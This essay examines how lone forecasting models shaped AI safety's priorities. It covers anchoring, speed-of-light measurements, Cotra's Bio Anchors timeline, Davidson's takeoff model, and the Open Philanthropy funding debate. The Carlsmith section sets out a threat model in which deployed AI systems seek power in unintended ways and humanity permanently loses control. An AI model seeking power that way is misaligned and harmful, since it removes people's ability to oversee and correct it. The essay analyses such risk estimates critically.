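# How a Single Quantitative Model Shapes a Young Field's Priorities: AI Safety, Climate Science and Epidemiology

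## What a sole model is and how it can steer a field

A quantitative model is a calculation that turns stated assumptions into a number. Epidemiologists use such models to project deaths from a disease, and climate scientists use them to project warming. More recently, a small group of researchers has used them to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) might transform the world economy and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. An old field usually has several models of its central question, built by competing groups. A young field may have only one, or none. If it has one, that model can shape what people believe, study and fund, whether or not it is any good.

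AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, is a recent example. Most of its early models came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaking organisation that was also the field's largest early funder. People who know the field disagree about how much those models steered it, and judging that dispute first requires some idea of what would count as steering.

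### When a model has no rival

A model in this sense lets a reader who dislikes the answer find the step responsible, change it, and see what happens to the result. Many numerical forecasts do not allow this. Muehlhauser, who studied forecasts of advanced AI for Open Philanthropy in 2015 and 2016, found that almost none of them did. Forecasters cited surveys or trends in computer hardware and then added intuitions they had never put into words, so nobody could trace a disagreement to a particular figure in someone else's reasoning.

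A model is the sole one when no rival answers the same question in comparable detail, though people may still hold other opinions on that question. In Muehlhauser's preferred survey, of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, the median year for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person was 2050. The survey answers the timing question, but without enough detail for a critic to do much except prefer another year. A second detailed model is also not a rival if it answers a neighbouring question. For example, a model of how fast a disease spreads does not compete with a model of how many patients the hospitals can treat. Being the sole model is also a matter of degree, and a model may be alone one year and have competitors the next.

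One model may still be much better than none. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky recalled that he and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy, which he then co-led, had first discussed their arguments about AI with researchers and economists. They could not state the case clearly enough to give anyone a fair chance to refute it, so they wrote technical reports and paid outside experts to review them. He hoped that a definite public claim would attract anyone who could refute it. That defence seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on critics responding and being willing to question how the calculation is set up as well as the figures in it.

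### Anchoring

The simplest way for a lone number to influence people is anchoring, the pull of an early number or framework on later judgements. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. The true figure was 35%, according to CCSP (2008), a draft US Climate Change Science Program report on handling uncertainty. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

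The starting number can also come from a person's own half-finished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from one to eight. The median answer was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had probably multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

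Later work supports the general anchoring effect but casts some doubt on the wheel result. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested four anchoring questions, taken from a study later than the 1974 one, on 36 samples and found the effect for every question in every sample. People who first read that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants guessed a population of 1.03 million on average, while people who read that it had fewer than 5 million guessed 3.00 million. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, pooled 2,601 measurements. High and low anchors pushed estimates apart by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large by the usual standards of psychology, and the effect stayed large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But it was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was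 a random number. It was also weaker when people had an incentive to be accurate, which goes against the 1974 result.

The weak results for random anchors give little reassurance about models, because a model's output is not random. But that also means people can have good reason to move towards it. Someone who knows nothing about Chicago and learns that it has more than 200,000 inhabitants ought to use that information. Likewise, a researcher who moves towards the result of a careful calculation may be learning from it. To show that a model has anchored a field harmfully, one has to show that people moved further than the evidence justified, or that they did not move when the evidence changed.

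### The speed of light from 1935 to 1957

The history of physical constants suggests that scientists are susceptible too, though people guessing at trivia may be a poor guide to scientists who spend years on a single quantity. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) examined how far published values were from later, better ones. Drawing on their work, CCSP reports that for roughly 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bar on the recommended speed of light excluded the value accepted today.

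Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, gives the figures for the most striking stretch of that history.

| Year | Basis of the value | Speed (km/s) | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Rotating mirror | 299,774 | ±6 |
| 1937 | Modulated light | 299,771 | ±15 |
| 1940 | Modulated light | 299,771 | ±10 |
| 1941 | Refinement of the 1937 work | 299,776 | ±14 |
| 1942 | Recommended value | 299,776 | ±4 |
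| 1947 | Waves in a metal resonator | 299,793 | ±9 |
| 1949 | Modulated light over several kilometres | 299,796 | ±2 |
| 1949 | Radar | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 |
| 1957 | Officially adopted value | 299,792.5 | ±0.4 |

Measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1941 lie within 5 km/s of one another and some 17 km/s below the modern figure. The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed them and issued the recommended value of 1942, with an uncertainty of ±4 km/s. Later results clustered four times that distance from his value. In 1957 Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four different methods, had agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. In his view, a delicate experiment at first gives results far from the accepted value because the apparatus has faults, and the investigator looks for faults only until the results come close to that value.

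Looking for errors in surprising results but not in expected ones is enough to bias results toward the old value, even if nobody cheated or trusted that value very much.

Besides the clustering, the error bars were too narrow. Isaac points out that Birge had proposed 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, and that the ±6 on the 1935 measurement was also his. Birge had divided the 1935 observations into good and bad ones and used the spread of the good ones. The spread of all of them is ±13.3, which puts the modern value an unremarkable 1.3 standard deviations away. So one influential reviewer supplied both the number that others compared their results with and an error bar that made it look more certain than it was. Such overconfidence is common. CCSP cites laboratory studies in which people gave ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it between 5% and 50% of the time.

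People who needed the speed of light for other work did much to correct the official value. British engineers who guided wartime bombers by radar found that it gave them inaccurate distances. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for land surveying, checked his equipment and calculations first and changed the value he used for the speed of light only as a last resort. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair at the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same discrepancy, and her result implied 299,792.3 km/s. Both could test the number against distances surveyed on the ground, whereas someone forecasting a single event decades away has much less to test against.

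The speed of light is not the only such case. Henrion and Fischhoff mention six measurements, all from before 1973, of a parameter that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well, but more accurate measurements since then differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains the gap.

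### What a model can fix

Birge's successors inherited a number. People who inherit a model get more than that, as the oldest style of AI forecast shows. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a human brain performs, R, and how many an affordable computer performs today, A. If affordable computing power doubles every d years, computers catch up with the brain after

d × log₂(R/A) years.

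Suppose, for illustration, that the doubling takes two years. The wait is then about 20 years if the brain is a thousand times ahead, and about 40 years if it is a million times ahead.

First, such a model can set the number people start from, here 20 or 40 years. A comparable figure in climate science is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

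A sole model can also determine which variables people in the field argue about. A critic who thinks the brain does a thousand times more computing than the forecaster assumed will add 20 years to the answer, but still accepts that the date depends on R, A and d. The formula has no term for the difficulty of writing the software. Yet most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to considered software the real bottleneck, and every software adjustment he had seen added to a hardware forecast appeared to be a guess.

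A sole model can also influence the units in which people measure progress. A better algorithm can reach the same performance with less computation, but a chart of operations per second will not show that improvement. Muehlhauser thought this was perhaps the most important weakness of the whole approach. A field that relies on such a chart will notice each new chip but may overlook a year of progress in algorithms.

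Numbers are probably the easiest of these to replace, because the next edition of the model brings new ones. Variables and units can outlast them. Two people who reject a forecast for opposite reasons may still use its variables and units to argue with each other for years.

Muehlhauser suspected that something similar had already happened by 2016. Simple hardware extrapolations agreed closely with what experts said in surveys, but he thought the experts may have been strongly influenced over the preceding 15 years or so by the widely known extrapolations of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He did not test this impression. If it is correct, the agreement was little better evidence than the agreement among the light measurements before the war.

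### From a model to a field's priorities

A model can affect priorities by changing what people believe, which research they choose, or where money goes. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

Measuring a model's effect on belief would require people's estimates from before and after they met the model. Movement towards its answer could reflect anchoring, ordinary learning or deference, which means adopting another person's estimate without forming one's own. Estimates may also move less than one might expect. Muehlhauser sometimes changed a colleague's mind about a component of their forecast, such as how much weight to give past failed predictions, but the colleague's overall estimate rarely shifted. He concluded that the estimate might never have depended on the components they had discussed, and allowed that the same might be true of his own forecasts. If he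 is right, a new model could change what people cite much more than what they think.

A model can influence what researchers work on even if they do not believe its answer. Someone may think the forecast date is far too late and still spend two years studying the computing power of the brain, because everyone is arguing about that input. The date itself also influences researchers who accept it. A researcher who thinks only ten years remain will tend to favour work on existing systems, while one who thinks fifty remain has time to start with theory.

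Of the ways a model can steer a field, funding requires persuading the fewest people. Where one funder dominates, a few staff members can redirect much of the field because of an estimate, and applicants will follow regardless of what they privately believe. But a funder's grants and a model can agree without either having caused the other. A funder that already thinks a problem is urgent may make grants to address it and also commission a model to examine that view. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time.

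### AI safety between 2015 and 2020

In early AI safety, a model could influence grants very directly. The field was small, and its main source of money was Open Philanthropy, which began making grants in it around 2015 and 2016. There was also no established discipline of forecasting outside the field. Muehlhauser called the forecasting of advanced AI a "small field", and his review relied heavily on the work of Katja Grace and Paul Christiano at AI Impacts. About 70% of the individual predictions that AI Impacts had collected came from three groups: the first generation of AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

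Little had changed by 2021, when Karnofsky wrote that no field of experts was devoted to these questions. He accepted the complaint that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He also disclosed that many of the reports behind his conclusions came from Open Philanthropy, which had produced them to inform its grantmaking. Work from a single funder can still reflect different opinions, and Open Philanthropy says in the introduction to *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that it has no institutional view of AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree.

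A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated level, and people often summarise it by its median. The usual level is transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's 2016 term for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2021 Karnofsky estimated that the chance of transformative AI was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. The timeline depends on the level chosen. Muehlhauser suggested defining human-level AI as a machine that matches the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, but said that someone interested in the job market might prefer 70%, which an AI could presumably reach sooner.

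Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a chosen level of ability to a higher one, and takeoff speed is how long that takes. In Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, for example, takeoff runs from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. A median forecast of 2060 for the arrival of transformative AI is compatible with a takeoff of one year or twenty.

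A risk estimate is the probability that advanced AI leads to a stated catastrophe, such as humanity losing control to AI systems. It generally comes with conditions, which people tend to drop when they repeat it. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy argued in 2022 that an AI takeover was more likely than not, assuming that companies race to train the most powerful systems they can by the most straightforward method. In 2020 she had drafted Bio Anchors, the report that gave the field a timeline whose parts could be examined separately. It uses the computation needed to train transformative AI to estimate when such AI will arrive.

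## How the early models of timelines, takeoff and risk worked

Cotra thought the older hardware forecasts dated advanced AI too early. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about Bio Anchors, she told Daniel Filan that they had underestimated the computation needed to search for a program that would give intelligence to a computer as powerful as the brain.

Machine-learning researchers train a model by letting it attempt a task an enormous number of times and adjusting it as it goes. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), known as Bio Anchors, Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for them. She defined a transformative model as one that would make the economy grow about ten times faster if it were copied and used everywhere.

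### The six estimates

The compute requirement is the number of operations needed to train such a model. Cotra first estimated it assuming developers had only 2020 algorithms, then accounted for later improvements in a separate step. Three of her six estimates start from the processing power of the brain, and she gave those three a combined weight of 65%.

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, from a separate Open Philanthropy report by Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires roughly once a second, and each firing may correspond to one to ten operations. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computing power as the brain, or 10¹⁶ operations per second. Such a model could transform the economy without doing everything a brain does, which lowers the estimate. But engineers' designs are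 usually less efficient than nature's, and she thought this mattered more.

A neural network stores what it has learned in parameters, numbers that training adjusts. From the ratios in existing networks, Cotra inferred that her model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them. Larger networks need more training examples, and she assumed that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. That comes to about 10¹³ examples, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter. The requirement is then

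training operations = F × H × D,

where F is the operations per second of experience (10¹⁶), D is the number of examples (10¹³) and H is the seconds of experience that each example takes. The central values multiply to 10²⁹ × H. Cotra's own distributions centre nearer 10³⁰ × H, and Shah suspected that this was because she had multiplied whole distributions where he had multiplied medians.

H, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, was her biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how much experience a model needs before it gets one useful signal about how well it is doing. (The evaluation organisation METR later published a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a finished model can complete.) A model that predicts the next word gets a signal at every word, so its H is about a second. A model that learns to run a company may go years before getting a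 signal about whether a decision was good. Cotra considered a short case with a median of 32 seconds, a medium case of 8.8 hours and a long case of about a year. In the medium case H is about 32,000 seconds, so the requirement is 32,000 × 10³⁰, or about 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

She argued for a long horizon on the grounds that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution had selected for over generations lasting months or years. A shorter horizon might be enough if researchers could divide long tasks into short steps, or if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones. Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

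The other three estimates use different biological quantities:

- The lifetime estimate is the computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because existing systems needed far more data than a person does. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had read about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text.
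- The genome estimate keeps the brain-based processing speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and a horizon of years. Cotra doubted it. If it were right, a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had produced one.
- The evolution estimate counts the operations in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took 10²¹ creatures alive at a time, each with the processing power of a nematode worm, for 10¹⁶ seconds. That makes 10⁴¹.

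Some of these distributions gave a sizeable probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation were enough, a company would already have trained a transformative model, so she cut off the lowest values. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime estimate and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

| Estimate | Median requirement in 2020 (operations) | Weight |
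|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default and thought it about 80% likely that this much computation, or less, would be enough. She raised that to 90% for the evolution estimate. She then gave 35% to the three lowest estimates together and 30% to the medium horizon, which left 15% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution. For the final 10%, she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century, though she said that 25% would also be defensible.

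Some summaries give different medians. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander listed 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ for the three brain-sized networks and 10²⁴ for the lifetime estimate. The lifetime number is Cotra's figure before her adjustments, and his weights match hers. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's largest figure by converting the energy that reaches the Earth from the Sun into operations, at the efficiency of a human body or brain. Their upper limits, 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰, are two to five times smaller than Cotra's figure, a small difference in a table that spans thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

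### When someone could pay

The other half of Bio Anchors projects three trends, including the price of computation. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, and Cotra assumed this number would double every 2.5 years before levelling off. Prices had recently fallen more slowly than that, but the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of technology.

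Cotra next estimated spending on the largest training run. The most expensive published run had cost about $1 million and was for AlphaStar, a system that the AI company DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft. She expected a $1 billion run by 2025 and a $100 billion run by about 2040. The big technology companies each held $50 billion or more in cash, and she thought they could borrow several times that for a promising enough project. In the long term, she capped spending at 1% of the largest national economy's annual output, a limit she based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

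Better algorithms reduce the computation required. Hernandez and Brown, two researchers at OpenAI, had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the estimate, because researchers cannot aim directly at a transformative model that nobody has yet trained, as they can at a benchmark. She also capped the total gain at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

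In a rough calculation for 2040, the number of operations a dollar buys has doubled eight times since 2020, to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹, so the richest buyer's $100 billion buys about 3 × 10³⁰. The medium-horizon requirement has meanwhile halved ten times, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ operations, which is still ten times more than that buyer can afford.

Cotra repeated this comparison for every year and for the whole distribution of requirements. With her best-guess inputs, the probability that somebody could afford the training run was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The probability of transformative AI could be lower, because companies might have the computation but lack data or suitable training tasks, or higher, because they might find a cheaper route than one giant model. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded her median to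 2050. She thought the inputs could plausibly support a median anywhere from 2040 to 2080. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

### The calculation in one line

Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If it grows at a constant rate, the model reduces to

years = log(requirement ÷ current compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute).

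If training requires 10³⁵ operations, a little above the medium-horizon estimate, and the largest run to date used 10²³, about as many as AlphaStar, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, closing the gap takes 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years from 2020, which is 2042.

The full model gives a date ten years later, mainly because growth slows. Spending rises fastest before 2025. After that, spending grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, operations per dollar by 1.3 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.2 to 1.4, for a combined factor of between 2.3 and 2.6. At that pace, closing the same gap takes 29 to 33 years, even before the ceilings on each trend take effect. The requirement is also a distribution with a long upper tail. The long-horizon network, the evolution estimate and the possibility that neither is enough together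 have 35% of the weight. Because 10% of the probability is not assigned to any year, the median is the year by which about 56% of the remaining probability has accumulated.

The formula also shows that the date depends much more on the growth rate than on the compute requirement. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years, and switching from the lifetime estimate to the evolution estimate moves it by about 23 years. If effective compute grew tenfold a year instead, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude would close in 12 years.

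Yet most of Bio Anchors is about the requirement. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Of all her figures, she considered the hardware prices "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the industry's own forecasts. Readers who argued about nematodes and genomes were focusing on the requirement, although the forecast was less sensitive to it than to the other half of the calculation.

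Others have changed the model's inputs. Alexander altered the weights, cut the spending cap to a tenth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, used predictions from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Hadshar's version of Cotra's model, and hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years. With the requirement unchanged, the median became about 2090.

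With those inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. But when the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The slight difference in how the two questions defined transformative AI can hardly explain a ninefold gap. Most of these forecasters probably did not accept the model at all, and they could not express that by supplying numbers for its variables.

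Cotra labelled the report a work in progress and asked readers not to share its key charts on social media. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years and to understate it beyond about fifty years. She told Filan that the requirement alone spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and she thought people should still be very uncertain after reading the report. Karnofsky made a more limited claim for it in *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful.

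### Davidson's takeoff model

In Bio Anchors, hardware and algorithms improve at rates set in advance, however capable AI becomes. Davidson dropped that assumption in his 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In his model, a training run with more effective compute produces an AI that can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research. Human researchers then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so chips and algorithms improve faster. AI also earns more money, which attracts investment in still larger runs. The next run therefore has more effective compute than it would have had under the old trend, and the cycle repeats.

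A much simpler calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes 10,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grows steadily by a factor of 3.6 a year, this takes about seven years. Now suppose that the share of tasks AI can do, f, rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and that progress becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast because people move to the tasks AI cannot do. Progress is then 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20% of the tasks, twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%. With this speedup, the transition takes just under three years instead of seven.

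Davidson's model has more parts, and some of them slow the acceleration. Each improvement in chips or algorithms takes more research than the last, and the tasks AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the others. He gave about even odds that takeoff, the period between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and all of them, would last less than three years. With a training requirement in the same range as Cotra's, the model reached full automation in the early 2040s, roughly a decade before her median, because AI was speeding up the research. Little of that difference comes from the early years, when AI does too few research tasks to speed up progress much.

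The result depends heavily on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation does, and nobody had a good way to measure that. Davidson acknowledged that he had not modelled training data as a separate input, though a shortage could delay everything. He also kept Cotra's central assumption that enough effective compute produces the required abilities. Anyone who rejected that assumption had reason to reject both models, so his is a poor check on hers.

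### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report he also wrote for Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, business or hacking. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

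| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
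| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these rough subjective probabilities and rounded their product to 5%. Most of them are not based on a trend or measurement. He based the first figure partly on Cotra's forecast, and she had taken her starting point for the brain from him. The total leaves out catastrophes that skip a step or happen after 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not publish six new figures.

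One objection is that this method tends to produce low numbers whatever the subject. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this tendency the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump won the following year. Silver listed six hurdles, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%.

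Yudkowsky gave several reasons for the bias. People rarely give any step a probability close to 100%, so every extra step lowers the product. They also find it hard to fully account for the earlier steps having already happened. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so his estimated chance of clearing the fifth should rise. In Carlsmith's case, if deployed systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then people have been bad at controlling AI, and the fifth probability should reflect that. Finally, a list of necessary steps can hide other routes to the same outcome.

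One can reply that the multiplication is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account. The bias comes from the people who supply the numbers, and splitting a claim into steps was partly meant to correct the opposite bias. Tversky and Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts, so a single overall guess about an AI catastrophe may be too high. The estimates for individual steps can also be too high as well as too low. Raising each of the first five of Carlsmith's figures by ten percentage points gives a product of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%.

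So the objection is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but it does not provide a better number. A simple check is to ask the same question in fewer steps. Carlsmith's figures imply a 52% chance that people will be able to build these systems by 2070 and have strong incentives to use them and, if so, about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts the four probabilities behind that 10% but finds it far too low when they see it on its own has probably made the mistake that Yudkowsky described.

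## Three views of what the models did to AI safety

Yudkowsky's objection to Carlsmith's method is part of a broader criticism of Open Philanthropy. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) argues that the organisation made bad estimates of timelines and risk, let them determine its funding, and promoted them at the expense of sounder views. Yudkowsky had already been saying this in private. In December 2025 he posted it on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and invited anyone with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

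Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied by defending its decisions more than its forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected advanced AI much sooner than Cotra did, defended her model while rejecting her dates. Their replies and earlier writings give quite different accounts of what the models did to the field.

### Yudkowsky: bad estimates controlled the money

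Yudkowsky took Cotra's median of about thirty years and Carlsmith's 5% as typical of what Open Philanthropy believed. He recalled its staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises. Because the field had one main funder, an applicant who rejected the premises had few other places to apply.

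Yudkowsky thought the staff were earnest but underestimated how hard it is to keep one's beliefs independent of what friends and funders like to hear. An organisation can let dissenters speak, invite them to its parties and still spend its money as if they were wrong. Researchers then adapt to what it funds. If a funder's staff think a catastrophe is unlikely and decades away but want some papers just in case, the successful applicants will tend to be those comfortable writing such papers. Yudkowsky thought those papers tended to do more harm than good.

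Yudkowsky also criticized the publicity, and gave Open Philanthropy no credit for having said publicly that advanced AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. In his analogy, a steamship has hit an iceberg and one passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats. A man in a much more expensive suit then stands up and announces that, according to his own expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week. He is warning of danger too, but people who listen to him will not hurry to the lifeboats.

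He thought "I don't know" would have been a better answer than Cotra's. He said the point of his long reply to her in 2021 was that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

One participant in the LessWrong thread disputed that Yudkowsky had only ever said "I don't know". In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he posted a remark about whether a child conceived that month would live to see kindergarten. Both were partly jokes, but together they suggest a median between 2028 and 2030. The participant guessed that Cotra's 2020 view implied that AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone would arrive around 2056. He reckoned that Yudkowsky would be closer than Cotra if such AI arrived before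 2037, and he gave that about a 55% chance.

Yudkowsky answered that it is fair to ask someone who calls an estimate invalid which way it is wrong, and that he had spent years telling people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". That is a reasonable defence of the bet, but it does less to show how a grantmaker could have used "I don't know". A grantmaker who must choose between funding five-year doctorates and experiments on this year's systems is acting on some view of the date, even if nobody writes it down.

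Other replies addressed what people had believed. Yudkowsky had included "Oxford EA" in the charge, the Oxford branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord responded with results from an exercise he ran in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Eight people each drew a curve of their beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, added his impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

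These figures count strongly against the claim about Oxford but hardly at all against the claim about money. Yudkowsky had said in advance that private dissent would not change his mind. He wanted evidence that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled large grants, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. One recollection in the LessWrong thread supports his case. A participant remembered a confidential talk given in 2018 by roughly two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without also concluding that it was dangerous. If that was common, the rest of the field saw only published estimates that were more conservative than the private ones.

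A few people questioned whether the estimates were bad. Cotra's definition of transformative AI implies world economic growth of 20% to 30% a year, and the researcher Matthew Barnett still gave 2045 as his median date for growth that fast. Karnofsky, who did not rely on this defence, now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031. He accepted that his old numbers might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

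### Karnofsky: a rough model was better than none

In 2021 Karnofsky justified publishing by citing Cunningham's Law, the half-joking rule that posting a wrong answer in public draws out the right one. He and his colleagues had looked for a fatal flaw in their case and found none, but he thought the people able to find one might consider the subject too silly to bother with, or that nobody might be expert enough yet. He argued that making the claim better known and more influential would help in either case, because influential claims get more scrutiny. He thought this was the best course even for someone who only wanted to learn that the claim was false.

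He wanted to act before a mature field of experts existed. He compared the situation to a version of climate change in which emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not yet exist. In that situation, waiting decades for the science before cutting emissions would be a bad idea. He accepted some risk of self-delusion in order to act in time.

Cunningham's Law only helps if somebody recognises the right answer when it arrives. Yudkowsky believes that his 2021 critique had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky answered it publicly in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, but the critique did not lead to a revision. He wrote that he used Cotra's model to inform his timelines, and that its resemblance to earlier biological forecasts did little to undermine it. Yudkowsky also pointed to Open Philanthropy's prize contest for essays that challenged its views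 on AI. He said that all the money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, and that events then moved the other way. Another participant thought this was weak evidence, because Open Philanthropy had only run the contest because the cryptocurrency company FTX started it and then collapsed, and Open Philanthropy's staff did not seem excited by the entries.

Karnofsky gave a better example in the LessWrong thread. He recalled a public exchange in which Kokotajlo argued for earlier dates, and he now thinks Kokotajlo was more correct. A definite claim had drawn a good correction, as Cunningham's Law predicts, but the correction did not prevail at the time. The largest revision to the framework came from inside the organisation. An engineer who worked on Davidson's takeoff report said its basic model and argument were in a spreadsheet by December 2021, about fifteen months after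 Cotra shared her draft. Publishing the model may still have helped, since it gave Davidson something specific to extend. But an outside critic would have had good reason to doubt that the effort was worthwhile, and Yudkowsky says this is why he didn't put in more.

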